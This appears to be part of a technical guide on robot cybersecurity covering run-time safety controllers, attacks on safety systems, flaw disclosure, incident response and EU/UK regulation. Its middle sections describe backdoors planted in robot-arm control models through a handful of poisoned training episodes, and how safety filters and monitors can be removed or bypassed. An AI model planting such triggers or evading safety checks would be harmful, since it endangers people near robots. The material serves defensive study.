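The slower reaction adds 1.2 m to the stopping distance, more than the braking takes. This is a good reason to keep the stop decision out of the main software, and especially out of the cloud. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) warns that a safety check can make the right decision too late to matter.

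The formula also gives the highest safe speed for a given sensor. If the safety sensor detects people at 1 m, the robot may drive at up to about 1.6 m/s with a reaction time of 0.2 s, but only about 0.8 m/s with a reaction time of 1 s. These figures assume level ground and a person who stands still. On a 10% downhill slope, gravity cancels roughly half of the braking, and the stopping distance rises from 0.86 m to about 1.4 m. A person walking towards the robot at 1.5 m/s covers another 1.4 m in the 0.95 s the robot takes to stop on level ground.

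The last row of the table shows what an attacker gains by doubling the speed, so the safety-rated controller should handle both the speed limit and the braking. Spring-loaded brakes that close when they lose power will stop the wheels regardless of what the main computer does, whereas brakes that need a software command may never close.

### Handing control to a simpler program

A robot that cut its power at every doubtful moment would get little work done. Run-time assurance is less disruptive. *SOTER* (2018) describes a programming framework for it that divides the robot's control into three parts. An advanced controller does the normal work but has not been proved safe. A safe controller is simple enough to verify in advance, though usually slower or clumsier. A decision module checks the robot's state at regular intervals and switches to the safe controller when necessary. Some aircraft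 already have a similar system to keep them from hitting the ground. In the example in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), the safe controller only rolls the aircraft and pulls up.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, built such a system for a wheeled robot with a top speed of 1.5 m/s, intended for parcel delivery on pavements. The robot had to stay within 1 m of its planned path. Before any driving, the team calculated every combination of sideways error and heading from which a simple path-following program could return to the path without crossing the limit. This took a laptop about 100 minutes for each version of the program. While the robot drove, it made the following decision every 0.05 s:

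1. The advanced controller proposes a speed and a rate of turn.
2. The decision module predicts the robot's position and heading a little later if it follows that command.
3. It estimates how sharply the path bends and looks up the positions and headings from which the simple program can recover on such a bend.
4. If the prediction is among them, the robot carries out the proposed command. If not, the simple program takes over.
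5. The simple program keeps control until the robot is close to the path and pointing along it.

Suppose the robot is 0.5 m from the path and driving away from it at an angle of 30 degrees. If the decision module looks ahead by 15 steps, or 0.75 s, it predicts a sideways error of

0.5 + 1.5 × 0.75 × sin 30° ≈ 1.06 m

and the simple program takes over at once. If it looks ahead by a single step, it predicts 0.54 m, which may still seem recoverable.

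The length of this look-ahead was crucial. Jäger and colleagues deliberately made the steering fail and measured how far the robot strayed. In an idealised simulation, looking one step ahead kept it within 1 m in all 4,000 runs. With the same look-ahead, the real robot strayed by as much as 11.44 m, because its wheels slip and its motors respond late. With 10 steps it crossed the limit in two of nine combinations of control program and path. With 15 steps it stayed within 0.68 m in all nine. The faults occurred at random, so an attacker who chose the worst moment might make the robot stray further, but the 15-step version has a fair margin.

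The decision module examines only the proposed movement and where it would lead, so it works the same way whether the cause is an intruder, an ordinary mistake or a backdoor. It is one of the few protections against poisoned data that don't require finding the poison or knowing the backdoor's trigger. In their last test, Jäger and colleagues used a neural network trained on recordings of a human driver as the advanced controller. In three runs on an outdoor track, the robot never strayed more than 0.41 m, and the simple program stepped in briefly about once per run. The network was not poisoned, so the test shows that the method works with a learned model but not how well it would work against a backdoor designed to get around it.

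### How run-time assurance can fail

Jäger and colleagues wrote their decision module as ROS 2 software, and they list only one computer for the robot, an Intel processor. If everything runs on that processor, an attacker with root access could remove the decision module. *S3A* (2012) addresses this problem by putting the safe controller and the decision module on a separate chip, so the safety limits hold even if malware has infected the advanced controller. The chip also needs trustworthy position data, because a robot with the wrong position may leave the pavement while its calculated error is zero.

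Verifying a safe controller in advance can be difficult for a complicated robot. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) instead run checks while the robot is operating, and they prove that this is safe under their assumptions. The checks require more computing during operation, when the robot has the least time for it.

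The designer also has to decide what happens when the check fails. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a filter placed between a VLA model and a real SO-101 arm to keep the arm away from a moving object. The arm touched the object in 3 of 16 trials with the filter and in 11 of 16 without it. When the filter can't find a movement that satisfies its rules, it lets the model's original command through, and Agarwal acknowledges that there is no certified fallback. That may be acceptable in research on models that make accidental mistakes, but an attacker would try to create this situation, so a product should slow or stop the robot instead of letting the command through.

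### Harmful actions within the limits

A robot can do the wrong thing without exceeding its safety limits, because those limits apply only to how it moves. In *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in models that control two commercial arms, a FANUC and an xArm, by altering only five training episodes. When the trigger object was in view, the arm did what the attacker wanted in 80% to 100% of trials, such as dropping a screw or a reel of solder wire while lifting it. The researchers designed these movements to stay within the arms' limits on joint position, torque and force, so they should not trigger a safety controller.

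A movement that harmlessly drops a screw would be dangerous with a pan of hot oil. Sabotage can also be too small for any safety limit to catch. Quarta and colleagues changed one control setting on the ABB arm and shifted its path by less than 2 mm, which can be enough to ruin a workpiece. Stopping these attacks requires other measures, such as inspecting the finished parts. Zhang and colleagues also tried removing suspicious background objects from the camera image before the model processed it. The backdoor then worked in one of five trials, compared with three or four of five after further training on clean data. Removing background objects wouldn't help if the trigger were on the workpiece itself.

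Like the mower's blades, a sharp tool on an arm can injure someone well within the usual limits. Suppose an arm may push with 50 N, roughly the weight of a 5 kg bag. Over a blunt surface of 10 cm², that is 5 N per cm², which is unpleasant at worst. Along a knife edge with an area of 0.1 cm², it is 500 N per cm², so a force limit chosen for a gripper doesn't prevent injury when the gripper holds a knife.

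*RoboSafe* (2025) describes a software guardrail for a small arm controlled by GPT-4o. In one test, the guardrail stopped the arm from swinging a knife around, though only after the arm had picked it up. Such a guardrail could be useful against a misguided model, but an attacker with root access could turn it off. It would be better to keep dangerous tools out of the main computer's control. A mower's safety controller can cut power to the blades and brake them whenever it detects a lift, a tilt or a person nearby. A kitchen robot can keep its knives in a rack that only the safety controller can unlock, and only when a guard separates the arm from people.

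### Robots that fall when they lose power

Cutting the power works well for a wheeled robot on level ground, but a standing humanoid collapses. Assume that it weighs 35 kg and that its centre of mass drops by 0.5 m. The fall releases

35 kg × 9.8 m/s² × 0.5 m ≈ 170 J

which is nearly four times the energy of the 90 kg mower driving at walking pace. On a staircase it could be much more. An emergency stop that drops the robot onto the person who pressed it is obviously a poor design.

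In an emergency stop, a legged robot should crouch before its power is cut. Crouching requires working balance software, and if that software runs on the main computer, the attacker controls the emergency stop. The crouching program should therefore run on a separate safety chip, with its own motion sensor and a direct connection to the motors. A timer then cuts the power after, say, two seconds, even if the robot hasn't finished crouching. Brakes in the joints can slow its fall in that case.

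Drones have the same problem, but worse. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) describes a drone that hands control to a simple safety controller after a fault or an attack, instead of switching off. But balancing on two legs is harder to verify than following a path, and none of the experiments above tested run-time assurance on a humanoid. Until someone has done this convincingly, keeping people at a distance is the more dependable protection. They should stay at least the robot's height plus its stopping distance away from it.

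### Stopping a whole fleet on purpose

A sensitive safety system gives an attacker an easy way to cause an outage. Quarta and colleagues note that someone who repeatedly triggers a robot's safety checks can keep it stopped indefinitely. They quote an executive of the robot maker FANUC, who said unplanned downtime can cost up to $20,000 of potential profit per minute.

Making stops easier to undo would also let an attacker undo them, so it is better to give the physical button and the login-protected network stop different rules for restarting. After someone presses the button, the stop has to be reset at the robot, whereas an authorised operator can cancel a network stop remotely.

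If one employee needs 5 minutes to inspect and restart each of 40 warehouse robots by hand, restarting them all takes 3 hours and 20 minutes. An operator might accept that delay once, but not every day, so it should limit how many robots one account can stop. Somebody must always be able to stop all the robots at a site in an emergency, and a hard-wired button at the site is safer for this than a cloud command.

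### Attacks on the safety controller itself

These protections all fail if an attacker can reprogram the safety controller. Attackers have done this at an industrial plant, though not to a robot. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) describes a 2017 attack on a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. The attackers moved from the office network through the plant's control network to its safety system, which used Schneider Electric's Triconex controllers to shut the plant down in an emergency. The Triton malware changed the controllers' firmware in memory, which gave the attackers complete remote control of them.

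Bugs in the malware limited the damage by causing several controllers to detect an anomaly, and the plant shut down safely. Investigators then found the malware, which the US government attributes to a Russian state research institute. Triton is strong evidence that separating a controller does not by itself keep attackers out, and that well-funded attackers consider safety systems worth the effort.

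Schneider fixed the flaw in June 2018, but the FBI warned nearly four years later that older controllers were still in use. The FBI recommends keeping safety controllers in locked cabinets and on an isolated network, with a one-way link for any data that other systems need from them. Triconex controllers have a key switch that has to be in the "program" position before anyone can change them. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advises setting an alarm for when the switch is in that position and removing the key.

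A robot can have small versions of the same protections. The safety controller should accept new settings only through a port under a locked cover, and only while a key switch is turned. It can send its status to the main computer over a one-way connection. Makers of large fleets will find this inconvenient because they want to adjust safety settings remotely. A reasonable compromise is to let remote updates lower a speed limit but never raise one.

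Since 2017, ABB has patched or mitigated all the flaws that Quarta and colleagues reported. They had also complained that safety standards did not cover attacks, but the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, now does. The risk has grown in other ways, because more arms now work beside people without a cage and learned models control some of these arms. The flaw that Universal Robots fixed in 2026 shows that attackers can still find ways to reach an arm's controller over a network.

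### Testing with hostile commands

A tester can check this layer directly by replacing the main software with a program that sends any command an intruder might send. The tester also disables the protections in the main software so that only the independent ones remain.

Testing starts in simulation because nobody can get hurt there. The Robot Report's *VicOne releases free NVIDIA Isaac Sim cybersecurity extension* (2026) describes a tool that, according to its vendor, applies attack scenarios to a manufacturer's own robot model and shows developers whether the robot departs from its task or exceeds its operating limits. Testers can then combine real and simulated parts. In *alurity, a toolbox for robot cybersecurity* (2020), a simulated attacker attacks a real ABB robot arm with either a real or an emulated controller.

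The last stage of testing needs the real robot, because simulations can be too optimistic. In an experiment by Jäger and colleagues, one step of look-ahead seemed to be enough in an idealised simulation and 10 in a more realistic one, but only 15 worked every time on the robot. These final tests need a fence, blunt tools, a padded dummy and a second way to cut the power. Quarta and colleagues skipped the tests that might have destroyed their robot arm and asked an experienced technician to judge the effects instead. That was sensible for researchers with a $75,000 set-up, but a manufacturer can afford to lose a few robots in testing.

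| Hostile command | Result that counts as a pass |
|---|---|
| Drive at full speed towards the dummy, forwards and in reverse | The robot stays below its speed limit and stops before contact |
| Leave the permitted area | The robot stops inside the boundary |
| Raise the speed limit or ignore a safety sensor | The safety controller refuses and keeps its old settings |
| Restart after someone has pressed the emergency stop | The motors stay without power until someone resets the stop at the robot |
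| Start the blades while the robot detects a person | The blades get no power |
| Go silent while the robot is moving | The robot stops within the watchdog's time limit plus the braking distance |
| Stand up again during an emergency crouch (legged robots) | The robot continues to crouch and then loses power |

A robot designed to make light contact needs a force limit instead of the "before contact" requirement. The tester should measure speed and distance with an outside camera or sensor, because the robot's own record could be wrong in the same way as its software.

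The robot passes only if it stays within the limit in every run. Averaging the runs could hide a failure, since a robot that stops 0.5 m short of the dummy nine times and hits it once has a good average. If 30 independent runs all succeed, the true failure rate could still be almost 10%, at the 95% confidence level. After 300 successful runs, it is unlikely to be above 1%. The runs should include the worst conditions the maker allows, such as a full load on a wet downhill slope.

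A maker's test results may no longer apply to a robot after the customer changes a tool, a load or a safety setting, so the customer needs to repeat the important tests. In a survey by Quarta and colleagues of 20 respondents, 60% had customised their robots' safety measures, and about 30% found the standard ones too restrictive.

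## Repairing flaws and responding to an attack

A robot that passes all these tests will still need repairs, because researchers and criminals keep looking for flaws after it goes on sale. The damage a flaw causes depends largely on whether a fix reaches the robots before an attacker does, and whether the operator has a plan in case it doesn't.

### From a private report to a public fix

In coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a flaw reports it privately and gives the maker time to fix it before publishing. VicOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* describes how the company handles reports about other firms' robots, following the standard ISO/IEC 29147:

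1. A researcher sends VicOne an encrypted report with a working demonstration.
2. VicOne reproduces the flaw to confirm that it is real.
3. It reserves a CVE.
4. It works with the maker on a fix.
5. It publishes an advisory on a coordinated schedule.

Researchers who report a flaw often give the maker a deadline to fix it, typically 90 days, because the maker has less reason to hurry without one. If the deadline passes without a fix, they may publish the flaw anyway. Hackaday's *Unitree Humanoid Robot Exploit Looks Like a Bad One* (2025) defends this as a way to warn owners and point out workarounds. Publishing also helps attackers, so the case for it is stronger when owners can act on the warning. Unitree owners could at least turn Bluetooth off, but Shark owners could do little except disconnect their vacuums, because the flaw was in SharkNinja's cloud.

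### How the makers responded

| Flaw | Maker learned of it | Public | Repair | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniPwn (Unitree) | 14 May 2025 | 20 September 2025 | Unitree said on 29 September that most fixes were complete | Updates available on 7 October 2025 did not fix it |
| UniBLEed (Unitree) | About May 2026 | 27 August 2026 | Cloud between 1 July and 6 August; firmware on 1 September | The researcher confirmed the cloud repair but has not checked the firmware |
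| DJI Romo | Late January 2026, according to DJI | February 2026 | 8 and 10 February | DJI says it has resolved the issue |
| Shark | 1 March 2026 | 13 July 2026 | 20 July | SharkNinja says it has "completely addressed" the flaw |
| Yarbo | Before May 2026 | 7 May 2026 | In stages after publication | Yarbo says it has revoked the old tunnel credentials |
| Vision 60 (Ghost Robotics) | Date not published | 27 July 2026 | None reported | No fix in the advisory |

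Unitree handled its two cases very differently. According to a timeline from AHA!, the company warned in July 2025 that fixing UniPwn might take years. The researchers told IEEE Spectrum that Unitree stopped answering them that month. Unitree's later claim to have finished most of the fixes was at best premature, since AHA! confirmed on 7 October that recent updates did not fix the flaw.

In 2026 Unitree repaired the cloud part of UniBLEed before Laflamme published his findings, but the firmware update came out five days after he published. The Hacker News could not identify a fixed version at the time. Unitree also paid Laflamme a bug bounty, a reward for reporting a flaw privately. Paganini reports a bounty of $5,000 for the two attacks, while Modern Robotics & A.I. gives a total of $6,700, which may include other findings. According to Paganini, Laflamme called the collaboration close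 to ideal.

DJI was the fastest. It told Popular Science that both patches installed automatically and that it had found the flaw through an internal review. But according to Tom's Hardware, it also paid a $30,000 bounty to Azdoufal, the engineer who had stumbled on the flaw.

SharkNinja took 141 days to repair its flaw, although that repair was also on the server. It acknowledged the report on 12 March, said on 27 April that it was reviewing the flaw, and then missed its target of 10 July. CyberInsider's *Millions of Shark robot vacuums vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026) reports that tokay0 published after the 90-day period expired. Rogerson dates the patch to 20 July, a week after publication. Publicity may have hastened the patch, but SharkNinja had already promised one for July.

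Yarbo initially defended its design. Sims reports in *Your Yarbo lawnmower is a backdoor into your Wi-Fi network* that the company's dismissive replies convinced Makris that it would act only if he published. TechRadar's *Attack of the AI lawnmowers?* reports that neither Makris nor Hollister found the first repairs convincing, because those repairs left Yarbo's remote access in place. Yarbo made the remote-access tunnel optional only later.

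In July 2026, INCIBE listed no solution for the flaws in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, and Modern Robotics & A.I. still quoted that listing on 4 December. The company may have repaired the robot without announcing it, but operators should assume that the flaws remain until Ghost Robotics names a fixed version.

### An AI tool that finds flaws in hours

The AI study by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, published in March 2026, suggests that makers will receive many more such reports. Their tool, CAI, started with only the names of the three products: a Hookii lawn mower, a Hypershell exoskeleton and a HOBOT window cleaner. A human operator guided the work and stepped in when a test reached a maker's cloud servers.

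The tool produced 38 findings in about 7 hours: 9 in the mower, 12 in the exoskeleton and 17 in the window cleaner. The researchers rated 30 of them high or critical. They estimate that human experts would have needed 33 hours, which would make the tool almost five times as fast.

That estimate is probably generous to the tool. An independent team of people tested the exoskeleton in about 5 hours and got similar results. If CAI spent a third of its 7 hours on the exoskeleton, it was only about twice as fast as that team. The count of 38 is also somewhat inflated:

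- two findings came from reading code and have no working attack;
- one appeared once and the researchers could not repeat it;
- one is a guess based on a chip's usual settings;
- two concern data-protection law.

That leaves 32, which is still a lot for three products. Alias Robotics makes CAI and sells a defence product for robots, so it benefits from the result. The researchers rated the severity themselves and describe their timings as approximate. But the main flaws were of familiar kinds, such as missing authentication and shared credentials, so a tool could plausibly find them quickly.

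Similar evidence comes from other software. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Anthropic's Claude models found 11 of 21 known past bugs without hints, and more than a hundred new ones in one part of the Linux kernel. Anthropic sells Claude, so this evidence isn't disinterested either. Many robots run Linux, so their makers will have to deliver repairs for some of these bugs too.

Finding flaws faster doesn't speed up repairs. A maker that fixes two flaws a week would need 19 weeks to clear 38 findings. Hypershell told the researchers that it "is not pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports or external security research submissions." Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues consider this typical of East Asian makers, but the pattern doesn't hold well in 2026. DJI and Unitree repaired their cloud services sooner than the American company SharkNinja did.

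The researchers also decided not to request CVEs because they think the system does little to get products repaired, so an owner who searches a CVE database for one of these robots may find nothing and wrongly conclude that it has no known flaws.

For an operator with slow updates, the important quantity is the time between the first working attack and the installation of the fix. If a maker publishes a flaw and its fix on the same day,

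days exposed = days until the robot installs the fix − days until an attacker has a working attack

Suppose a fleet takes 60 days to install an update. If an attacker needs 45 days to develop an attack, the robots are exposed for 15 days. An AI tool that cuts the attacker's time to 2 days would increase the exposure to 58 days. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite research in which language models reproduced attacks on published CVEs for an average of $2.77 each, so 2 days is not an extreme assumption.

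Makers can use the same tools before they sell a robot, when flaws are cheapest to fix. They can also save work by fixing the causes of flaws instead of each flaw separately, since one proper login check may fix several. An operator who can't update quickly has to rely more on separate networks and on safety limits that work even when the main software has a known flaw.

### Why repairs reach robots late

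A repair in the cloud protects every robot at once, but a firmware repair has to reach each machine, and some are offline. A lawn mower may spend October to March in a shed and miss a fix released in November, so in spring it should install waiting updates before it accepts remote commands. A warehouse robot that works day and night has to be parked during the update, so it needs a planned break.

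Changes to software that affects safety take longer. If the safety case relies on the old version, the maker may have to repeat tests and have an assessor approve the new one. A separate safety-rated controller lets the maker repair the main computer without changing the certified part.

Older models may get no repair. When reports of a backdoor in Unitree's Go1 robot dog appeared in 2025, the company answered that newer models were unaffected, according to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025). VicOne's disclosure policy excludes products that makers have marked as end-of-life, so a researcher who finds a flaw in an old robot may need to get help reporting it elsewhere. Without a repair, the operator can only keep the robot off every network or retire it.

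Some owners never update their robots, either because they don't know about the fix or because an earlier update caused trouble. Automatic installation solves most of this problem for home robots.

Together, these delays can leave a large gap. Suppose a maker still supports 90% of the robots that have a certain flaw, 85% of those come online within three months, and 90% of those install the fix:

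0.90 × 0.85 × 0.90 ≈ 69%

Almost a third of the robots are then still vulnerable after three months.

### How many robots have to install the fix

With a wormable flaw, a robot's risk also depends on how many others have installed the fix. Let R be the number of robots that each infected robot would infect if none had the fix. If a share p has it, each infected robot infects on average

R × (1 − p)

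others. The worm dies out if this number is below 1, which means that

p > 1 − 1/R

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how many people need a vaccine. For R = 4, more than 75% of the robots need the fix.

| R | Share that must have the fix | New infections per infected robot at 69% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | More than 33% | 0.5 |
| 2 | More than 50% | 0.6 |
| 4 | More than 75% | 1.2 |
| 10 | More than 90% | 3.1 |

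If 69% of robots had the fix, a worm with R = 4 would keep spreading. At 80%, each infected robot would infect an average of 0.8 others, and an outbreak that began with one robot would reach an average of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5 robots before it ended. Passing the threshold therefore keeps outbreaks small, but robots without the fix can still be infected.

The formula assumes even mixing, meaning that every robot is equally likely to come within range of every other, which isn't true of real fleets. Suppose a maker has ten warehouse customers with 100 robots each, and eight of them install the fix on all their robots while the other two don't install it at all. Then 80% of the robots have the fix, which is above the threshold for R = 4, but a worm could still infect most of the 200 robots at the two unprotected sites. Each site should therefore calculate the share of its own robots that have the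 fix.

Nobody has measured R for any robot. Laflamme's test used two G1s, so the first could infect at most one other, whatever the true value of R. R is probably much higher in a crowded warehouse than on a street where one house in fifty has a robot. If a worm spreads through the fleet service, each infected robot might reach thousands of others. With R = 1,000, the threshold would be 99.9%, and the only practical remedy would be to repair or shut down the service.

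Operators can also lower R while they wait for a fix. If turning off Bluetooth on half of the robots reduced R from 4 to 2, the threshold would fall from 75% to 50%.

### What to do after a break-in

An office security team often starts by disconnecting the infected computer. With a robot that can be dangerous, because the robot may be carrying a load or may go on following its last instruction. The response should therefore begin with the machine's movement:

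1. Bring the robots to a safe stop, using a control that the attacker can't reach, such as a hard-wired button. Keep people away. Cut the power to the motors but leave the computers running, because switching them off erases evidence in their memory.
2. Isolate them from Wi-Fi, mobile networks, Bluetooth and the fleet service. Some robots have a second connection that is easy to overlook. The Hookii mower, for example, has a mobile link that its owner can't switch off through any documented setting.
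3. Preserve the logs from the robots, the fleet service and the network, along with camera recordings. Note where each robot stopped and what it was holding. Rely on copies stored elsewhere before the robot's own log.
4. Revoke credentials, including those of technicians and outside suppliers. Unitree blamed the Go1 intrusions on a stolen management key for another company's tunnel service.
5. Restore trusted software and models. Close the attacker's way in, then install software from before the break-in through a cable and compare the safety settings with a saved copy.
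6. Check the maps and training data that the robots have collected since the break-in, and set aside any model trained on them.
7. Notify the people affected, the maker and the authorities, often within a legal deadline. Anyone in physical danger needs a warning during the first step.
8. Return the robots to service in stages, starting with a few in an area without people.

If the attacker is still active in the fleet service, someone should revoke credentials there while others isolate the robots. The robots' motors should be off before this starts, because an attacker who notices they are losing access may do something drastic.

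Restoring a robot's software can be harder than restoring a laptop's. Makris warned that malicious software on a Unitree robot could block new firmware, and the robot might then falsely report a successful update. The update file may also be untrustworthy, as in the Unitree flaw that NVD reported. The technician should get the file directly from the maker and, where the design allows it, write it to the robot's storage without using the robot's update program.

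A robot may still be dangerous after an attack even with clean software and new passwords, which are usually enough to make an office computer safe. If the attacker changed its map, the robot could drive into people. A poisoned episode left in the training data can also bring the problem back months later, in the next round of training.

### A break-in at a warehouse with 200 robots

In a hypothetical warehouse with 200 wheeled robots, a worker sees one driving along a pedestrian-only aisle at 2:10 on a Tuesday morning. She presses the site's hard-wired stop button, which cuts motor power to all 200 robots. Three are blocking a fire exit, so the shift leader has staff release the robots' brakes by hand and push them clear. He then tells everyone to stay off the robot floor.

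By 2:30 a network engineer has cut the robots' Wi-Fi off from everything else. She disconnects the fleet manager too but leaves it running. Its log, which the company keeps on a separate system, shows that somebody used a contractor's maintenance account nine days earlier and opened connections to 14 robots. Two technicians spend three and a half hours copying the storage of those 14, at 30 minutes per robot. They copy only the logs from the other 186.

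The company closes the contractor's account and issues new certificates to all 200 robots, since the intruder could have copied the old ones from the fleet manager. It also changes the Wi-Fi password and every operator's login.

The team now has to decide whether to reinstall 14 robots or 200. Nothing in the logs links the intruder to the other 186, but the intruder might have reached them from one of the 14 without going through the fleet manager. The team reinstalls all of them, and the fleet manager as well. At 20 minutes per robot, four technicians need

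200 × 20 minutes ÷ 4 ≈ 17 hours

The robot was in the pedestrian aisle because someone had marked that aisle as open to robots on the map on Monday evening. The last trustworthy copy of the map is nine days old, and workers have moved several racks since then, so a supervisor has to walk through the building and enter those changes again.

Each robot also records about three short clips of difficult situations a day for training. In nine days, the 200 robots record about 5,400 clips, and the company sets them all aside. An obstacle-detection model deployed on Friday was trained on some of these clips, so the team returns to the previous version.

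The night shift already knows about the danger. The company now tells the other shifts, the people the robots' cameras recorded, and the authorities. It also calls the robots' maker, because the same contractor services other warehouses and may have used the same password there.

By Wednesday evening the robots are ready for testing. Ten work in a fenced area on Thursday and Friday, 50 work over the weekend, and all 200 return on Monday. The warehouse has at most a quarter of its robots for six days, so it needs a plan for moving goods by hand.

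This intruder waited eight days before changing the map, and a two-day trial would not expose another who waited as long. The company therefore keeps watching for unexpected connections and map changes for several weeks after all the robots return to work.

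## Applying laws and standards and checking a maker's claims

Until recently, the makers of most connected products could choose whether to report that a product was under attack (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026, *Get Ready*). The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) has made some of this reporting compulsory, and several other laws set security rules for particular kinds of robot.

| Rule | Robots covered | Main security duty | Applies from | Has the date moved? |
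|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK product security rules | Connected consumer robots | No shared default passwords; a contact for reporting flaws; a published support period | 29 April 2024 | No |
| EU radio equipment rules | Robots with a radio link that can reach the internet | Protect networks, personal data and payments | 1 August 2025 | Yes, by a year |
| CRA, reporting | Most connected robots | Report exploited flaws and severe incidents | 11 September 2026 | No |
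| EU Machinery Regulation | Industrial arms, warehouse vehicles, robotic mowers | An attack must not make the machine dangerous | 20 January 2027 | Unchanged in August 2026, despite requests for a delay |
| CRA, remaining duties | Most connected robots | Secure design, security updates, a software inventory | 11 December 2027 | No |
| EU rules for high-risk AI in machinery | Machines whose safety depends on certain AI systems | Still to be written into the Machinery Regulation | Commission must act by 2 August 2028 | Yes |

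EU product rules generally apply to each unit when the maker first supplies it, not to each model. A warehouse that orders 40 robots in late 2027 could therefore receive some supplied before the CRA's main requirements take effect and some supplied after. A sensible contract would require all 40 to comply.

### What makers have to report

According to the *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, manufacturers must report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. ENISA runs the website for these reports. The duty began on 11 September 2026 and also covers robots sold before that date, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

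The deadlines, which itcko's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) also lists, start when the maker learns of the attack. If a mower company finds out at noon on a Monday that criminals are exploiting a flaw, it has to:

1. send an early warning by noon on Tuesday (24 hours);
2. send a fuller notification by noon on Thursday (72 hours);
3. send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

For a severe incident, the final report is due a month after the fuller notification.

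The third deadline, for the final report, depends on when the maker fixes the flaw, so a slower repair gives it more time to report. A maker that took 141 days, as SharkNinja did, could wait until day 155 to send its final report. The main CRA duties will require makers to repair flaws "without delay" from December 2027, but they don't set a number of days.

The reporting duty also doesn't cover most of the flaws in the earlier sections. A flaw is "actively exploited" only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious attacker has used it, so a researcher's demonstration doesn't count. The flaws in DJI, Shark and Yarbo robots would probably not have required a report, since nobody has confirmed malicious use of them. The Ecovacs flaws that let strangers spy through the vacuums probably would have required one if the spying had happened after the duty began. An owner therefore can't assume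 that a robot has no serious flaws because none have been reported.

A report about an unrepaired flaw would help an attacker. The European Commission's *CRA reporting* explains that the national response team that receives a report may, in exceptional circumstances, delay sending it to teams in other countries.

From December 2027, the CRA will also require makers to sell products without known exploitable flaws and with secure default settings. Makers will have to provide security updates for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. The act covers a maker's cloud service if the robot needs it for one of its functions, so it should cover most fleet services. Makers of most products will assess their own compliance, so a CE mark will usually mean that the maker has declared its robot compliant without an outside check.

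### Machinery that attackers must not be able to make dangerous

The Machinery Regulation is the EU law that most directly addresses whether a hacked robot can injure someone. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* quotes part of its requirement 1.1.9, "protection against corruption". Under this requirement, connecting another device to the machine, directly or remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation. The maker must also protect safety-critical software and data against deliberate changes, and the machine must keep evidence of any interference with them. Under requirement 1.2.1, control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard.

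A new mower with a shared login like the one in Yarbo's app probably could not meet these requirements. The regulation normally covers robotic mowers, but it generally excludes robot vacuums because household appliances come under other EU rules.

Four industry associations asked the Commission to postpone the security requirements until 11 December 2027, when the CRA's main obligations begin to apply. *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026), from CECIMO, which represents machine-tool makers, argues that the requirements are unclear, the matching technical standards will come too late, and makers will have to go through compliance twice in one year. According to IBF Solutions, the associations estimate costs of over one million euros for each platform architecture and up to five million euros in additional costs for some makers. The European trade union confederation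 replied that hazards from remote access are not new, and that companies that have not prepared by now would not do so with more time.

The technical standard EN 50742 is supposed to tell makers how to satisfy the requirements. The minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) give October 2026 as the target for publishing it. Even on that schedule, makers would have had about three months to apply it, but they don't need a standard to know that machines shouldn't all share one password.

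The same minutes, from April, record that the Commission expected no delay. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), published in August by the French occupational risk body EUROGIP, still gives 20 January 2027 as the starting date. An older safety certificate remains valid until it expires, but the maker may need a supplementary one for the new security requirements. A buyer who receives a certificate from before 2027 should ask for the supplement.

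### Radio equipment and the UK rules

The EU's radio equipment rules already apply to Wi-Fi and Bluetooth robots. According to Product Compliance Institute's *EU* (2025), they aim to prevent harm to networks, protect personal data and privacy, and prevent fraud. The rules apply to the equipment, but the missing authorisation check that exposed DJI's vacuums was on the company's servers. The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) will cover more of the system, and the EU is repealing the delegated regulation behind the radio rules to avoid regulating the same products twice.

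The UK's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act covers consumer products that can connect to the internet or a network. Its regulations require a password to be unique to each product or chosen by the user. A maker may not derive passwords from serial numbers unless it uses a sound cryptographic method, so whether Yarbo's new root passwords comply would depend partly on the formula it uses to generate them. The rule does not cover cryptographic keys, so a shared Bluetooth key like the one behind UniPwn would probably not break it.

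The UK rules also require makers to publish how to report a flaw and how long they will provide security updates. The rules set no minimum period, so a maker can comply by publishing a very short one. Great Britain has its own machinery law, but the EU Machinery Regulation will apply in Northern Ireland, as the Northern Ireland Assembly explains.

### Two industrial standards and their certificates

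IEC 62443 is a family of standards for the security of industrial control systems. It can apply to robot arms, warehouse vehicles and the systems that manage them, but a vacuum maker would rarely use it. The parts that matter most to a buyer are:

- 4-1, on how a company develops products, including how it looks for threats, tests software and handles reports of flaws;
- 4-2, on the security functions of a single component, such as a robot controller;
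- 3-3, on a complete system of components.

The standards define four security levels by the kind of threat each is meant to resist. Level 1 covers casual or accidental misuse, and level 2 covers deliberate attacks with simple means and general skills. Level 3 covers attacks with sophisticated means and knowledge of industrial systems, and level 4 covers attacks that also have extensive resources behind them. If AI tools give beginners some of the knowledge needed for level 3 attacks, a maker that chose level 2 a few years ago should review that choice.

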